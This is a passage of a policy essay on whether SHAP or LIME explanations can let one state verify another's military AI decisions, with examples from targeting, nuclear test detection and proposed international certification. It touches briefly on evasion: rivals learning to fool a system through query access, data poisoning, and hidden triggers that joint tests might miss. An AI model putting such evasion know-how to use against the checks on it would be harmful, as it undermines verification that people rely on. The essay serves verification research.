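State B also cannot tell whether the chart describes the model that State A used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies a similar gap in proposals for AI treaties, several of which need extra assurance that the deployed model is the one the developer trained. State A could have provided that assurance by publishing a code calculated from the model's weights, as in the cryptographic systems for banks. It would have had to do so before the strike, because a code published afterwards would prove very little.

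Even if State A explains the right model, the SHAP explanation may be inaccurate. A real targeting system would use images and signals, not two simple facts about a lorry. When researchers planted a known signal in photographs of birds, SHAP attributed only part of the importance to that signal.

State B could learn much more by running the system on the same recording with only the location changed, and with unlimited queries it would hardly need the chart. State A would probably refuse to allow this, because State B could use the answers to work out how to hide its real launchers. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Marijan (2025) warns that too much openness about a military system could show hostile actors how to poison its data or interfere with it.

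Officials may also be unable to interpret the explanations they receive. Vasile gives the example of a general or diplomat faced with a thousand pages of SHAP output. Large states can hire specialists, but expertise is uneven across states. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina (2026) reports that participants repeatedly raised this inequality in five regional consultations facilitated by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

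State B already distrusts the chart, so it is unlikely to be misled. Other governments, which have to decide whether to condemn the strike, are probably at greater risk. They would see a precise-looking chart and might have neither the staff nor much reason to examine it.

To check State A's account properly, State B would need most of the following:

| What State B needs | What it could establish | Why State A might refuse |
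|---|---|---|
| A code for the model, published before the strike | Whether the chart describes the model State A used | It has little reason to, but it must act in advance |
| The original sensor recordings | What information the system received | They reveal how good its sensors are |
| SHAP's settings and baseline | What the numbers in the chart measure | Another baseline may look worse |
| Permission to run altered inputs | Whether the location changed the result | State B could learn to evade the system |
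| Records of what the commander saw | Whether anyone relied on the stated reason | They may incriminate the commander |

None of this would show whether the lorry was carrying a launcher. Investigators would need to examine the wreckage for that, and State B controls the site.

### Explanations in military law and policy

State A's chart would also be weak evidence that the strike was lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, writes that the legality of a state's conduct in war often depends on whether the state's explanation is true. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions such as verifying the target. Sullivan argues that they cannot do this properly without knowing what a system's recommendation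 is based on.

Commanders have to make these judgments before they attack, so a chart that analysts produce afterwards can't show what a commander knew at the time, however faithful it is to the model. A chart would be stronger evidence if State A's records showed that the commander had seen and questioned it before the attack.

Sullivan also distinguishes several reasons why outsiders cannot understand a military AI system. The owner may keep it secret, the public may lack the technical knowledge, or the system may work in a way no human can follow. SHAP and LIME are meant to address the last problem. They do nothing about secrecy, which is likely to be the main obstacle between rival states.

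Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that soldiers need explanations at all. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on signals typical of radar stations and jammers. For more complicated systems, Wood thinks a soldier mainly needs to predict when the system will work and when it will fail, and learns this by training with that particular system. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused a mistake, while a long one takes too long to read in combat. Wood adds that explanations could weaken this more important training by making commanders think anyone can operate the system safely.

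*Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025) cites journalism suggesting that some Israeli operators spent about 20 seconds on each AI-recommended target in Gaza, often only to confirm that the target was male. An operator with 20 seconds would have little chance to examine a SHAP chart critically. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot say how typical such brief reviews were.

Wood assumes that the armed forces in question are trying in good faith to follow the laws of war. That is reasonable when discussing how a responsible army should train its soldiers, but a government cannot assume good faith when a rival gives it an explanation. Wood also accepts that explanations help engineers find out why a system failed. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan argues that investigators of a possible war crime need some explainability for a similar reason, to establish whether the system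 malfunctioned or a person was responsible. Wood and Marijan therefore disagree less than they seem to, because soldiers in combat and investigators afterwards have different needs. Investigators also have time to run the model, if its owner lets them.

Governments have so far promised each other little about explaining AI decisions. According to Sullivan, NATO's first AI strategy listed explainability as a core principle, but its revised strategy set no goals for achieving it. The 2023 US-led declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed by early 2025, does not mention explainability. Under it, states should use development methods and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Marijan calls this internal transparency, because each state commits to understanding its own systems. It is unclear whether states are willing to be as open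 with others, even their allies.

UNIDIR's consultations indirectly support the same conclusion. In an exercise, officials and other experts imagined buying three military AI systems, and each voted for the three safeguards they would prioritise from a list of ten. None of the ten required the system to explain its decisions. The closest were access to information about training and testing, and arrangements for digital forensics. For an electronic warfare system, independent review received few votes in every region. The exercise concerned states' dealings with their suppliers rather than with each other, UNIDIR wrote the list, and people who voted for other safeguards did not necessarily oppose outside review. Still, officials who give outside review a low priority when they buy a system are unlikely to welcome inspection by a rival state.

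Most proposals for building confidence between rivals don't involve explaining individual decisions. In *Trust by Design?*, Marijan recommends that states notify each other of accidents involving AI, invite observers to exercises and publish regular reports on their military AI. Afina reports that participants pointed to the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as a promising start. Governments may find these measures easier to accept because they reveal much less than query access would, but they don't explain a disputed decision.

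In *Reassurance in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Ngô Di Lân suggests that governments could use AI simulations to reassure their neighbours. For example, Cambodia could share a realistic visualisation showing that its planned Funan Techo canal would do little harm to the lower Mekong. But however realistic it looked, the visualisation would only illustrate Cambodia's prediction. To judge whether the prediction is right, the downstream countries would need the water data and assumptions behind the simulation, and preferably the chance to run it with their own figures.

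### Machine learning in nuclear monitoring

In nuclear monitoring, one state could use an AI system's finding to accuse another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that traditional monitoring relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently. Methods for interpreting neural networks are not yet mature enough to provide evidence that all AI experts would accept.

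*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. It proposes a way to check whether a state has carried out a very small nuclear test, which the existing worldwide network of sensors could miss. The United States has accused Russia and China of conducting such tests, which states usually carry out inside a steel vessel. Inspectors would measure the gamma rays that still escape from the vessel months later, and a model would use the measurements to estimate the size of the explosion.

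The researchers simulated 66 million measurements and trained a gradient-boosting model to predict whether a test had exceeded a chosen limit. The model made most of its mistakes close to the limit. With a limit equivalent to 10 kg of TNT, it wrongly cleared 2% of tests at 13 kg and wrongly flagged 13% of tests at 9 kg.

They then used SHAP to find which signals the model relied on, because decisions about possible violations must be "transparent and defensible". Signals from niobium-95 and ruthenium-106, both products of nuclear fission, were among the most important. This is a better use of SHAP than the lorry chart, since physicists from both states could look for the same signals in the raw measurements. The ranking also passed a practical test, in which a model that used only the top 20 signals at each of six limits classified tests virtually as well as the original.

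De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues also trained a model to estimate the size of a test from only the three signals with the highest average SHAP values. The model was much less reliable with this shorter list, and its estimates for the smallest tests were badly wrong. Niobium-95 matters most for those tests, but it was not in the top three when SHAP values were averaged over tests of all sizes. A state that cited the model's "three main signals" in an accusation about a very small test could therefore name the wrong ones without intending to deceive.

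SHAP would also be little help in recognising a false alarm. If the model wrongly flagged a 9 kg test, the explanation would probably list much the same signals as it would for a real violation. The accused state would do better to ask for the error rate at that size or for a second measurement. The method is also still a proposal based on simulations, and inspectors would need the accused state's permission to place a detector 20 cm from the vessel.

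Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) avoid post-hoc explanations in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*. They worked with real data from the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. Its software combines readings from seismic stations to identify possible earthquakes or explosions, but experts later reject more than 58% of these events. The experts check whether the readings fit the laws of physics. For example, if a station close to a supposed explosion recorded nothing, the explosion probably never happened.

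Cohen and colleagues turned this reasoning into a few scores, such as how well the silent stations fit the supposed event, and combined them in a simple model that experts can inspect. They compared it with random forests, which are black-box models that each combine many decision trees. They set all the models in the table to keep 95% of genuine events.

| Model | False events rejected |
|---|---|
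| Interpretable model | 59.2% |
| Random forest using the stations' raw records | 64.2% |
| Random forest using the raw records and the experts' scores | 71.7% |

The test year contained 61,658 possible events. If about 58% were false, choosing the interpretable model over the best random forest would give analysts about 4,500 more false events to review. An international body might well accept that extra work for a model whose reasons every member state can check.

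A model that everyone can read can also help a state hide a test. Cohen and colleagues left an event's location out of the final model, although including it might have improved the predictions, because a state could have looked for places where the model tended to dismiss events.

The bodies that inspect nuclear sites rely on people and testing more than on explanations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a workshop on AI in January 2025. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, concludes that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state's compliance. It advises rigorous validation of black-box results and suggests smaller, more transparent models for some tasks. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Trust* (Schanfein and Rynes, 2022) proposes a way to verify the AI-generated data streams that inspectors receive remotely.

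European inspectors already use one such tool to review surveillance video from nuclear sites. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), it reduced the events needing close review over six months from 700 to 11. The Centre, the European Commission's research service, attributes the inspectors' trust in the tool to a long period of testing in which they took part, and mentions no post-hoc explanations. An inspector can watch the 11 events, so the more serious risk is that the tool has wrongly discarded one of the other 689, which no explanation of the 11 would reveal.

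### Whether any government has used LIME or SHAP this way

None of these works documents one government giving another a LIME or SHAP explanation as evidence. Vasile's examples are hypothetical, and de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues applied SHAP to simulated tests. Governments often keep exchanges about weapons secret, so this could have happened without appearing in published research.

In the nearest real example, a government answered criticism without explaining its model. After journalists reported on the AI systems that Israel used to select targets in Gaza, Israel said that the systems did not choose targets without human involvement. According to Marijan's *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Israel gave little information about how the systems worked, and its assurances did not satisfy the critics. A feature attribution might have looked more convincing, but outsiders would have been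 no better able to check it.

### Interpretable models, joint tests and an international certifier

States could avoid some of these problems by agreeing to use an interpretable model for a shared task, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Vasile suggests a simple decision tree for checking whether countries keep their promises on carbon emissions. Every country could read the tree's rules but would still have to trust the satellite readings and shipping records used as inputs.

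Tshilidzi Marwala makes a similar proposal for predicting conflicts in *From Black Box to Watchtower* (United Nations University, 2026). He favours models made of readable rules that also mark cases where the evidence is unclear, so that diplomats can challenge a warning. But he expects the best systems to be hybrids, in which a complex model identifies a risk and an interpretable one explains it. The interpretable model is then a post-hoc explanation, and somebody has to check that it is faithful to the complex model.

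Joint testing suits systems too complicated to describe in readable rules. Experts from both states could choose the test cases and watch the system run on a secure computer. The tests would show how the system behaves, which is what Wood thinks its users most need to know. They would not reveal a hidden trigger that nobody tried, and good results may not carry over to new conditions. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that works well in Ukraine and is then sent to a desert. Allies are more likely than rivals to accept such tests, because each side learns the system's weaknesses.

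Commitments and cryptographic proofs reveal less. They could show that State A explained the model it actually used, with settings it had fixed in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers auditing AI systems privately through confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to process data without exposing them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is fairly optimistic about checking AI treaties through hardware, and argues that, with preparation, the secrecy problems would be no worse than those states managed in nuclear arms control. However, a proof that State A ran SHAP correctly would not have revealed the convenient baseline in the lorry chart.

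Vasile's main proposal is an "IAEA for algorithms", a neutral body that would certify explanations as accurate. Marwala likewise calls for independent international auditors with real authority. Such a body could examine a model that State A would never show to State B, which would ease the conflict between secrecy and checking. But the IAEA can measure nuclear material, whereas researchers have no agreed definition of a faithful explanation and no standard way to measure faithfulness. States would also have to give the inspectors access to their models. In early 2025, Marijan judged that outside certification of military AI did not appear possible in the near term.

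A certifier could begin with a narrower job than the one Vasile has in mind. As states used their models and sensor recordings, they would deposit codes for them with the certifier. After a disputed strike, its staff would confirm that the deposited model gave the reported score, then change the location and run the model again. For the lorry, the score would fall from 0.90 to 0.20, and the certifier could report that the district had raised the score without showing State B anything else about the system.
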